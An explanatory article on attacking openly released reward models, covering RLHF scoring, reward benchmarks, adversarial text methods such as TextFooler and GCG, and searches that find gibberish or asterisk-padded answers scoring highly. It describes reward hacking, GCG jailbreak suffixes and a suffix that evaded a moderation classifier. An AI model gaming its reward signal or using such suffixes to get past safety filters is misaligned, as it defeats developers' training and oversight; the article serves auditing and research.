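# White-box exploitation of openly released reward models

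## What a reward model is and what releasing its weights gives an attacker

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates how good the response is, usually as a single number. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage in training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to write answers that score highly. The reward model stands in for human readers because they could not rate all the text that a training run generates. A policy can also gain reward through the reward model's errors without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

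Several developers publish the weights of their reward models, meaning the learned numbers that determine every score. In white-box exploitation, someone downloads the weights and deliberately searches for a model's scoring errors, by scoring as many texts as they like or by calculating which change to a text would raise its score. Such searches have found that leading open reward models score some gibberish, and some responses that merely repeat the prompt, higher than competent answers. It is harder to tell whether ordinary training would ever produce the same text.

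### From a language model to one number

A scalar reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual construction, in which the developer replaces the final layers, which would predict the next word, with a linear layer that computes a weighted sum. In NVIDIA's version, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), this layer takes as input the network's internal state at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The layer reduces what the network has computed about the prompt and the response to a single number with no upper or lower bound.

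The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one of which a person or an AI judge chose over the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that the first response wins:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This loss is large when the rejected response scores higher, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's.

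Skywork gives an example on the download page of its 8-billion-parameter model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Jane has 12 apples, gives away 4, buys 1 and splits the rest equally among herself and two siblings. One response correctly gives each person three apples, while the other leaves Jane out of the split. The 8B model scores them 13.69 and −9.19, a gap of 22.88, which implies a chance of about one in 8.6 billion that the wrong answer would be preferred. Skywork's 27B model scores the same responses 0.56 and −8.5, which implies a chance of about one in 8,600. Both models rank the pair correctly, but their implied confidence differs by a factor of a million. A training set of roughly 80,000 pairs is hardly enough to justify a probability as small as the 8B model's.

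The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for a given prompt would not change the loss, so a score of 13.69 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to that prompt. The loss also constrains scores only for the kinds of text that appear in the training pairs. If no pair contains a string of random tokens, the score of such a string is a by-product of training on other text, and attackers look for text like this that happens to score high.

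### What the score is for

In RLHF the policy trains to maximise the expected score minus a cost for drifting away from the model it started as. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write the standard objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[R(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

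where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the starting model and $R$ is the reward model's score. The second term is the KL penalty. It averages, over the responses the policy writes, the logarithm of how much likelier each has become than it was at the start. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a response that the policy writes a thousand times as often as the starting model would costs about 0.35 units of reward. The penalty discourages strange text, though how well it protects against a faulty reward model is a separate question.

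In best-of-N selection, the developer samples N responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without any training. This can exploit an error in the reward model only if one of the N samples happens to trigger it, so it optimizes against the reward model much less strongly than a long training run does.

Developers also use reward models to filter data. Skywork selected part of its training set using scores from ArmoRM, an older open model. It kept a pair from WildGuard, a safety dataset, only when a preliminary reward model's ranking matched the label.

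Two other designs are process reward models and generative reward models. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the finished response, and developers use it mainly for mathematics and similar tasks. A generative reward model keeps its ability to write and gives its verdict in words. For example, the one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reads a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, then writes a helpfulness score for both and a ranking. NVIDIA now uses generative reward models to train its own language models. Its *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) report cites earlier work for the view that they generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. That view concerns unfamiliar answers that come up in training, and it leaves open how well a generative reward model withstands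 someone searching for its mistakes.

### The open models and how developers rank them

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts across chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt comes with a chosen response and a rejected one, and many rejected responses contain a specific fault, such as a bug in a program. A reward model gets a pair right when it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing would get half right. The best open model in the original paper scored 89.0 overall. By October 2024 the top score was 94.3, which left little room to tell good models apart.

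*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the earlier benchmark. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In five of the six domains, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the model scores every right answer above every wrong one. Leading models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the earlier benchmark.

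The scores below are from Malik and colleagues, except those for Nemotron, ArmoRM and the older 8B Skywork model, which are from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Open scalar reward model | Developer | Built on | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork | Llama 3.1, 8B | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1, 70B | 76.7 |
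| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | INF Tech | Llama 3.1, 70B | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Ai2 | Llama 3.1, 70B | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Skywork | Gemma 2, 27B | 75.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Skywork | Llama 3.1, 8B | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | RLHFlow | Llama 3, 8B | 66.5 |

Skywork's second generation has eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million preference pairs with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. NVIDIA's Nemotron family includes an older 340B scalar model. The company has since released generative reward models, including the judge it used for the RLHF of its largest current model (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Researchers still use the scalar models. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026), a benchmark for long research reports, tests Skywork's second generation, ArmoRM and Ai2's 70B model. Many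 open models are closely related. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 on the original RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

High accuracy on these tests does not reliably indicate a good training signal. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of best-of-16 selection across 113 reward models. When they ran RLHF with 17 of them, the correlation mostly disappeared. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some top scorers helped little because they were derived from a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between original RewardBench scores and RLHF results among the top-scoring models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly reports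 that the generative judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test was not necessarily the best one to train a policy against.

More basically, both benchmarks report an average over a fixed list of responses that people or language models wrote. A score of 84.1 therefore describes performance on plausible answers and gives almost no information about the worst text an attacker could find through a determined search.

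### Weights, scores or neither

Someone with the weights can compute gradients to estimate, at each position in a text, which replacement token would raise the score most. They can also inspect the network's internal activations, fine-tune a copy, and test an attack privately until it works. They can even score every possible short reply. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open models score every token in its vocabulary as a single-token reply to a question, which meant about 128,000 candidates for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

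An attacker with score-only access can submit text and read its score, but can't see gradients or activations. Trial and error still works, and some of the strongest attacks need only scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used scores alone to train a language model to produce nonsense that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader in the table above, rates above answers by GPT-5. "White-box" is therefore a slightly misleading label for much of this literature. For attacks like this one, public weights matter because they let the attacker compute unlimited scores, and each step of Zhang and colleagues' training used 512. The operator of a hosted scoring service could charge for that traffic, cap it or notice it, but can't do so when the model runs on the attacker's own machine.

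An attacker with no access to a reward model has to build the attack on another model and hope it transfers. The little evidence available suggests that such attacks transfer poorly. Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, found weak transfer involving attacks on a Skywork model and none between two Nemotron models. But if a developer trains with a published reward model, attackers already have access to its weights, even if the training run is secret. Because the open models are so closely related, a good guess at which one a developer started from might be enough, though this is speculation.

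### Who does the exploiting

The most common exploiter of a reward model is a policy in training, which exploits it unintentionally. The training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those the reward model scores highly by mistake. Publishing the weights doesn't help the policy, because it gets its scores either way. Its search is also limited because it starts from fluent text, training can reinforce only the responses it happens to generate, and a KL penalty usually discourages it from drifting far from a reference model.

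Someone might exploit a known reward model to get their text into a training set that the model filters, or near the top of a ranking that it decides. Releasing the weights makes this much easier, because they could adjust the text offline until it scores well and then submit it once. Such filters do exist, since Skywork has used ArmoRM scores to select data.

Auditors look for faults to report or repair them, and they face the fewest constraints because their text need not be fluent or useful to anybody. Most of the published evidence comes from auditors, and a smaller part comes from experiments that follow a policy through training. This research does not document real cases of a person gaming a filter; that possibility is inferred from what auditors can do. Evidence about auditors also transfers imperfectly to policies, because a successful audit proves that an error exists and that a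 deliberate search can reach it, but not that ordinary training will.

### When a high score counts as an error

Good answers are supposed to score highly, so a high score is an error only if something other than the reward model establishes that the response is poor. Bukharin and colleagues make this precise. An attack succeeds when it yields two responses to one prompt such that

$$R(x,y_1) > R(x,y_2) \quad \text{while} \quad R_{\mathrm{gold}}(x,y_1) < R_{\mathrm{gold}}(x,y_2)$$

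$R_{\mathrm{gold}}$ is meant to capture what people value. Nobody has that function, so researchers approximate it with a gold judge, which can be human annotators, a strong language model or, in synthetic experiments, a second reward model whose scores they treat as the truth.

The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to attack Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and submitted the resulting pairs to three judges. Human annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks, the language model DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. The paper's explanation is that adversarial text may fool language-model judges too, so their figures understate the true rate. This fits the 24% figure, but it fits less well with the results of a much cruder attack, which replaces words with synonyms, on Skywork's Gemma-based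 27B model. Humans confirmed about 20% of those attacks and Llama 405B confirmed 2%, but DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56%. The human figures also rest on only 50 samples per method.

The measured success rate also depends on the threshold for success. In the paper's synthetic experiment, synonym replacement succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the definition above. But swapping a few words leaves two nearly identical responses, and their order can flip by chance. Bukharin and colleagues therefore added a stricter criterion, under which the response must score above average on the target and almost two standard deviations below average on the gold judge. Under this criterion, synonym replacement never succeeded. The gold judge in that experiment was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, against which their own attack succeeded 83% of the time, as judged by humans. Its scores are therefore not ground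 truth, though it may still be an adequate judge of text that nobody has optimised against it.

Zhang and colleagues do not use a gold judge. They count an attack as successful when the response outscores GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and they rely on any reader being able to recognise the response as gibberish. This is a reasonable shortcut for degenerate responses, which have no useful content. One weakness that Bukharin and colleagues found in Nemotron's 340B model is that it gives unexpectedly high scores to some responses that lack punctuation. The shortcut would not work here, because an unpunctuated answer can still be correct and helpful, and whether its high score is an error depends on what it was compared with and who compared them.

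## How attacks on text classifiers were adapted to reward models

A text classifier sorts text into a few categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. Adversarial images are fairly easy to make, because the attacker can change every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so an attacker who knows which direction would help still has to find a real word in that direction. Researchers found several ways around this problem between 2017 and 2024, and attackers of reward models have since borrowed some of them.

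### Swaps guided by gradients

A network that reads characters represents each one as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place of the character that is present and a 0 everywhere else. Real text only ever produces zeros and ones, but the network's formula also accepts values in between, so it has a gradient. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this gradient to estimate the effect of a swap. If $J$ is the classifier's loss, replacing character $a$ at position $i$ with character $b$ changes the loss by roughly

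$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give these derivatives for every position and character. Without gradients, the attacker would have to run the classifier once for each possible swap.

The classifier in the main HotFlip experiment sorted news stories into four topics. It labeled a story about the Soweto township World news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made it label the story Science and Technology with 95% confidence. By changing up to a tenth of the characters, HotFlip made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of stories with at least 90% confidence. The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

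Swapping whole words was much harder. Changing "good" to "bad" flips the correct label as well as the classifier's, so the classifier has made no mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed swaps only between words with similar meanings and the same part of speech. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

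In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) added a few words in front of the unchanged original text. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, used it to propose replacements for each added word, and kept the combinations with the lowest actual loss. This produced a universal trigger, a single phrase that works on many different inputs. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the search excluded sentiment words.

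Another experiment used classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the word "nobody" made one of them label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. It also cut the accuracy of a different classifier, which had not been used to find the word, from 90.9% to 0.5%. Wallace and colleagues traced such words to known biases in the training data, which would explain why models with different designs shared the weakness.

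### Synonyms and styles

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which needs no gradients and is built for an attacker who can see only a classifier's predictions and confidence. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the prediction. Starting with the most important word, it looks up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that have the wrong part of speech or, by an automatic measure, change the sentence's meaning too much. It then tries the remaining ones until the label flips. In one negative review, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed the classifier's label to positive.

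TextFooler's main target was BERT, a 2018 language model that was then among the strongest for classification. The attack cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.0% to 6.6%. On short film reviews, it cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, using about 166 queries per review. Jin and colleagues also had people label 100 altered film reviews, and these labels agreed with those for the originals 92% of the time.

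In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) disputed how well these edits preserve meaning. They asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the edits kept a passage's meaning. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, below the 4 for "agree", and a grammar checker found more errors in half of the edited texts than in the originals. One edit changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues tightened the rules until people agreed that the edits kept the meaning, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Much of TextFooler's success had therefore come from edits that changed the text more than the method was supposed to allow.

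StyleAdv rewrites the whole sentence. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a paraphrasing model to put each input into five styles, including those of Shakespeare, the Bible and Twitter, and submitted the versions to the classifier until one fooled it. The attack succeeded on over 90% of film-review sentences against each of the three classifiers tested. In hate-speech detection, it succeeded on 51% of examples against BERT. As with TextFooler, an attack counts only if the rewrite leaves the correct label unchanged.

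### Blends of tokens

Another approach makes the text itself continuous during the search. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, tried an early version on text classifiers, and Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, developed one for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their attack learns a table $\Theta$ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. It turns each row into a set of weights using the Gumbel-softmax formula:

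$$\tilde\pi_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

Here $g$ is random noise and $T$ is a temperature that controls how widely the weights spread, with nearly all the weight on one token when $T$ is low. The classifier receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent them. This average varies smoothly with $\Theta$, so ordinary gradient descent works. Guo and colleagues added terms to the loss that favour fluent text and text close in meaning to the original. At the end, the attack draws real tokens from the learned weights and checks whether they fool the classifier. On news stories it reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%.

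Because this approach optimizes a blend of tokens, the real text drawn from that blend may work less well than the blend itself.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient, step by step

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, returned to swapping real tokens. Their target was a chatbot that refuses harmful requests, and they looked for a string of tokens that, added to the end of a request, would make the chatbot comply. The loss was the negative log-probability that the reply would begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". Their algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), repeats four steps:

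1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every position the attacker may change.
2. At each position, make a shortlist of the $k$ tokens that the gradient predicts would lower the loss most.
3. Pick $B$ swaps at random from the shortlists and run the model on each resulting text to get its exact loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest exact loss, then start again from the new text.

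Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 rounds on 20 token positions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each round has 640,000 possible single swaps. GCG shortlists 256 tokens for each position, which reduces the swaps to 5,120, and runs exact tests on 512 of them.

The exact tests are necessary because the gradient is only a local estimate. Suppose a vocabulary has three words, "red", "green" and "blue", which a model represents by the numbers 0, 1 and 3. The text is one word long, and a word with the number $e$ scores $2e - e^2$. The attacker wants a high score, so the loss is the negative of the score. The current word is "red", which scores 0. At $e = 0$, the score rises by 2 per unit of $e$, so its gradient with respect to the one-hot vector is $2 \times (0, 1, 3) = (0, 2, 6)$.

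| Swap | Linear estimate of the change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| red to green | +2 | +1 |
| red to blue | +6 | −3 |

The estimate is higher for "blue" because it is based on the score continuing to rise at the same rate, but the score peaks at 1 and is well below zero by 3. With a shortlist of two, GCG computes the exact score for both words and chooses "green". If the shortlist had only one word, GCG would test only "blue" and the score would drop to −3, because the published algorithm makes the best swap in the batch without checking that it improves on the current text.

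Zou and colleagues compared GCG with earlier methods by trying to make a model output exact harmful strings. On Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings, AutoPrompt for 25% and the Gumbel-softmax attack for none. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57%, 3% and 0%. AutoPrompt is an older method that is almost the same as GCG, but it picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there.

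In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) argued that the gradient in GCG is a "rather weak signal" and that an attacker can do without it. Their version tries one random replacement at each position, then tries more at the position that gave the largest improvement. Without gradients, it was about 30% more efficient than the original GCG against Vicuna-7B. Adding gradients back helped moderately, making it about twice as efficient as the original.

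Hayase and colleagues then attacked OpenAI's moderation classifier, text-moderation-007, whose weights are not public. It scores a text from 0 to 1 for each category of harmful content and flags the text if any score is too high. They searched for a suffix that lowered the sum of these scores across 20 harmful strings. After 2,000 requests to OpenAI's service, they had a 20-token suffix that left 99.2% of 554 other harmful strings unflagged, compared with roughly 34% without a suffix. The search already worked on a number instead of a label, much as it would with a reward model.

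### What changes when the target is a reward model

GCG is easy to adapt to a reward model. The attacker uses the negative reward as the loss and searches over tokens in the response instead of the prompt. It is harder to decide what the attacker should look for and when an attack has succeeded.

An attack on a classifier ends when the label flips, but a scalar reward model has no label to flip and no maximum score, so the search can continue for as long as the score keeps rising. The score is also what the attacker wants to raise, whereas GCG's loss against a chatbot is only a proxy, since the chatbot may begin with "Sure, here is" and then write nothing harmful. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GCG was run against a small Qwen model, 93.3% of attacks avoided a standard refusal phrase, but GPT-4o judged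 only 62.6% of the replies harmful. With a reward model, the attacker can read the score exactly, and the uncertainty is instead in the gold judge's assessment of whether the response deserves that score.

Tan and colleagues also found that GCG worked less well on larger chatbots. GPT-4o rated 39.9% of attacks as successful on a model with 1 billion parameters and 4.0% on one with 20 billion. This is limited evidence that large reward models are also safer, because the chatbots came from different developers. The low figure may also partly reflect a weak search, since the attack ran for 200 rounds of 100 tests, less than a tenth of the search that Zou and colleagues used.

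The attacker also has far more freedom with a reward model. TextFooler must stay close to a given text. For a 20-word sentence with 50 synonyms per word, it can produce at most about $10^{34}$ versions, before it removes those that change the meaning. An attacker who can write any 20-token response from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens has about $10^{102}$ options. The requirement to preserve meaning limited HotFlip's success to 2% on whole words, and it reduced TextFooler's success once Morris and colleagues enforced it properly. An auditor of a reward model can drop that requirement. Someone trying to get a particular text past a training-data filter can't, because the text has to keep its content. Their task is closer to evading a moderation classifier with a suffix.

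Although a classifier can be wrong about a single text, a reward is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards, so an attack on a reward model has to produce a worse response that scores above a better one.

An attack on a text classifier must change the prediction while the correct label stays the same, but an attack on a reward model must raise the score while making the answer worse. If replacing "each person gets three apples" with "each individual receives three apples" raises the reward by five points, the reward model is inconsistent, but the answer is as good as before. A policy that learned to prefer the second wording would not harm its users. By this standard, a synonym attack that never damages the text could never succeed against a reward model.

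### TextFooler and StyleAdv against reward models

Bukharin and colleagues tested TextFooler and StyleAdv on reward models, as baselines for an attacker they trained themselves. In their synthetic experiment, they had Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward label a set of preference pairs and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those labels. They then attacked the smaller model, treating the larger one as the gold judge. They used TextFooler to produce 50 or 100 variants of each ordinary response (the paper gives both numbers) and kept the variants whose scores rose most. For StyleAdv, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the responses in five styles, including Biblical prose and satire.

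They applied the two criteria introduced earlier. Under the loose one, the edited response only has to beat the original on the target and lose to it on the gold judge, by any amount. The strict one compares the edited response with the range of responses that the starting model normally writes:

$$Z_{R}\big(R(x,y_1)\big) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad Z_{\mathrm{gold}}\big(R_{\mathrm{gold}}(x,y_1)\big) < -1.96$$

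$Z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the average for such responses. The paper describes the gold judge's cutoff of −1.96 as the bottom 5%, but in a normal distribution it marks the bottom 2.5%. Suppose ordinary answers to a prompt average 4.0 on both models, with a standard deviation of 1. A synonym swap that raises the target's score from 4.0 to 4.3 and lowers the gold score from 4.0 to 3.9 meets the loose criterion. It would meet the strict criterion only if the gold score fell below 2.04.

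TextFooler, the synonym attack described earlier, met the loose criterion on 18.8% of the 128 test prompts and the strict criterion on none. StyleAdv met neither on any prompt. The 18.8% is weak evidence of a flaw in the reward model, because the attack had already selected the variants that the target scored highest and needed only a slight drop in the gold score. The target was trained on the gold judge's labels, so the two models probably scored answers in Biblical prose similarly, which would help explain StyleAdv's zero. Bukharin and colleagues did not report StyleAdv results on released reward models.

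The paper gives two reasons for the poor results: the attacks were not built for paired comparisons, and they were built for weaker models such as BERT. The first reason seems stronger, since an edit that preserves meaning can hardly make an answer much worse, whatever the model's size. The experiment also provides little evidence about gradient search, because neither attack uses gradients.

Bukharin and colleagues then ran TextFooler on three released reward models. They used the same three judges as for their own attack and applied only the loose criterion.

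| TextFooler's target | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 19.6% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13.2% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 17.9% | 38% | 2% |

The spread is not due to chance. The human figure for Skywork has a standard error of 5.6 points, so the true rate is plausibly between 9% and 31%, and both of the other figures fall outside that range. The judges' figures also fall in the same order for all three targets.

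Part of the explanation is probably how each kind of judge could register a tie. Human annotators could mark two responses as similar in quality. The language models compared each pair twice, once in each order, and an attack counted only if the model preferred the original both times. When two responses are almost identical, a judge that tends to favour whichever comes first will contradict itself and register no preference, which could explain Llama 405B's 2%. A judge that consistently marks down a single clumsy synonym would produce a figure closer to DeepSeek-R1's 56%. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how often each judge declared or implied a tie.

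The judges may also disagree because the question has no clear answer. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's edits often add a grammatical error or slightly change the meaning. Readers who give different weight to small faults may disagree about whether such an edit makes a long, otherwise helpful answer worse. The judges mostly agree when the fault is obvious. When Bukharin and colleagues used their own attack, which generates responses from scratch, against Skywork's 27B model, the human annotators confirmed 100% of the successes and each language model confirmed 99%.

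## Exhaustive and gradient search on released weights

TextFooler and StyleAdv edit existing text using only a reward model's scores. Someone with the weights can also search for high-scoring text from scratch. For very short responses, they can score every possible text, which is certain to find the highest-scoring one. For longer responses, they can follow gradients, which is much faster but may miss the highest-scoring text.

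### Scoring every one-token answer

For the exhaustive search, Christian and colleagues used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The answers they scored included word fragments, emoji, pieces of code and blank space. Nine of their ten models came from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters.

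Two of the models came from the same developer but gave quite different rankings. On GRM-Gemma2-2B, "LOVE" scored about +4.6, followed by words such as "felicity" and "wonder". On GRM-Llama3.2-3B, "freedom" came first with +3.4, and "opportunity" and "discovery" also scored highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violent crime, while the Llama-based model gave them mostly to code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Both models also scored some ordinary terms for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that these terms appear mainly in the rejected, unsafe responses in the training data.

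"Love" and "freedom" are reasonable answers, so their top scores aren't errors. No meaningless token came first on either model, and because the search covered the whole vocabulary, no other one-token answer to that prompt can score higher. Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical for longer answers. Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers, which would take 76 days to score at 10,000 a second. Three-token answers would take about 53,000 years.

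### How much the models disagree

Training doesn't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores, so the gap between the average token score on Skywork's first 27B model (−30.4) and on QRM-Llama3.1-8B (+16.6) isn't meaningful in itself. The spread matters more. Token scores had a standard deviation of about 3.5 on the Skywork model and less than 0.04 on ArmoRM. If a developer trained against both with the same KL coefficient and without rescaling the rewards, the penalty would be roughly a hundred times heavier relative to the reward with ArmoRM.

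Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The site had collected 1.8 million choices on more than 7,000 items. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users. Ignoring ties, two reward models therefore agreed on about 78% of pairs, and a reward model agreed with the users on about 65%.

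The disagreement is clearest at the top of each list. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one 8B model ranked "Sports bra" first and ArmoRM chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The models also ranked "Black people" far lower than the site's users did, at 6,591st on average compared with about 203rd. The users are not a representative sample and they also see pictures, so their votes are a rough gold standard, but no plausible correction would make "Sports bra" their top choice for the greatest thing ever.

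Some of the disagreement comes from the base language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) repeated the token search with 54 versions of the prompt. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, while Gemma-based ones did so for words about relationships. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings.

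They also found the same difference in the language models themselves, before any reward training. RLHF with a KL penalty makes a response more likely in proportion to the exponential of its reward, so the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities can serve as an implied reward:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two models, $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The raw ratio gives extreme values for junk tokens that neither model would write, so the researchers weighted it by how likely the models were to produce each token. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the result, "Freedom" had a higher implied reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. An attacker who knows only the base model of a secret reward model could therefore guess some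 of its preferences, though the study didn't test whether such guesses help an attack.

### Frequent words and reversed questions

Christian and colleagues also report that reward models overvalue common words, a bias that seems real but depends heavily on the question. When the researchers asked for the "best" thing ever, more frequent words scored higher on all ten models, compared with eight for the "greatest" thing and seven for the "worst". However, pleasant words tend to be common in English, which could produce the same pattern. After they controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant on only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but on eight for "worst".

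A good ranking should roughly reverse when the prompt asks for the worst thing instead of the best. The models favoured negative words for the "worst" prompt, but many tokens scored badly on both prompts and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. A noncommittal answer that suits opposite questions could help a policy earn easy reward, although one-word replies can't show whether this would also work in a full response.

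The wording also affected how finely the models distinguished words. For "best", scores on nine of the ten models rose more steeply with a word's pleasantness among positive words than among negative ones. For "worst", the slope was steeper among negative words, but on only five models. People who label preference data usually pick the better response, and Christian and colleagues suggest this may leave reward models less able to tell bad responses apart.

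### Following gradients on a 2B model

To search longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted GCG, the gradient-guided token search described earlier, and ran it on GRM-Gemma2-2B. They replaced the loss with a squared error on the reward and had the search swap tokens in the response. With only two to five tokens to change, ordinary GCG tends to return to sequences it has already tried, so they added fixes from the Faster-GCG variant.

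On the "greatest thing" prompt, using three tokens doubled the best single-token score. Starting from `x x x`, the search reached `** LIFE.`, which scored +9.4. Another run produced `** LOVE **`, which scored +9.0, compared with about +4.6 for "LOVE" alone. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies that people would prefer the version with asterisks about 99% of the time. Double asterisks mark bold text in Markdown, but with spaces inside them they normally appear as plain asterisks. "LOVE" is a fine answer, but the size of the bonus for adding asterisks is clearly an error.

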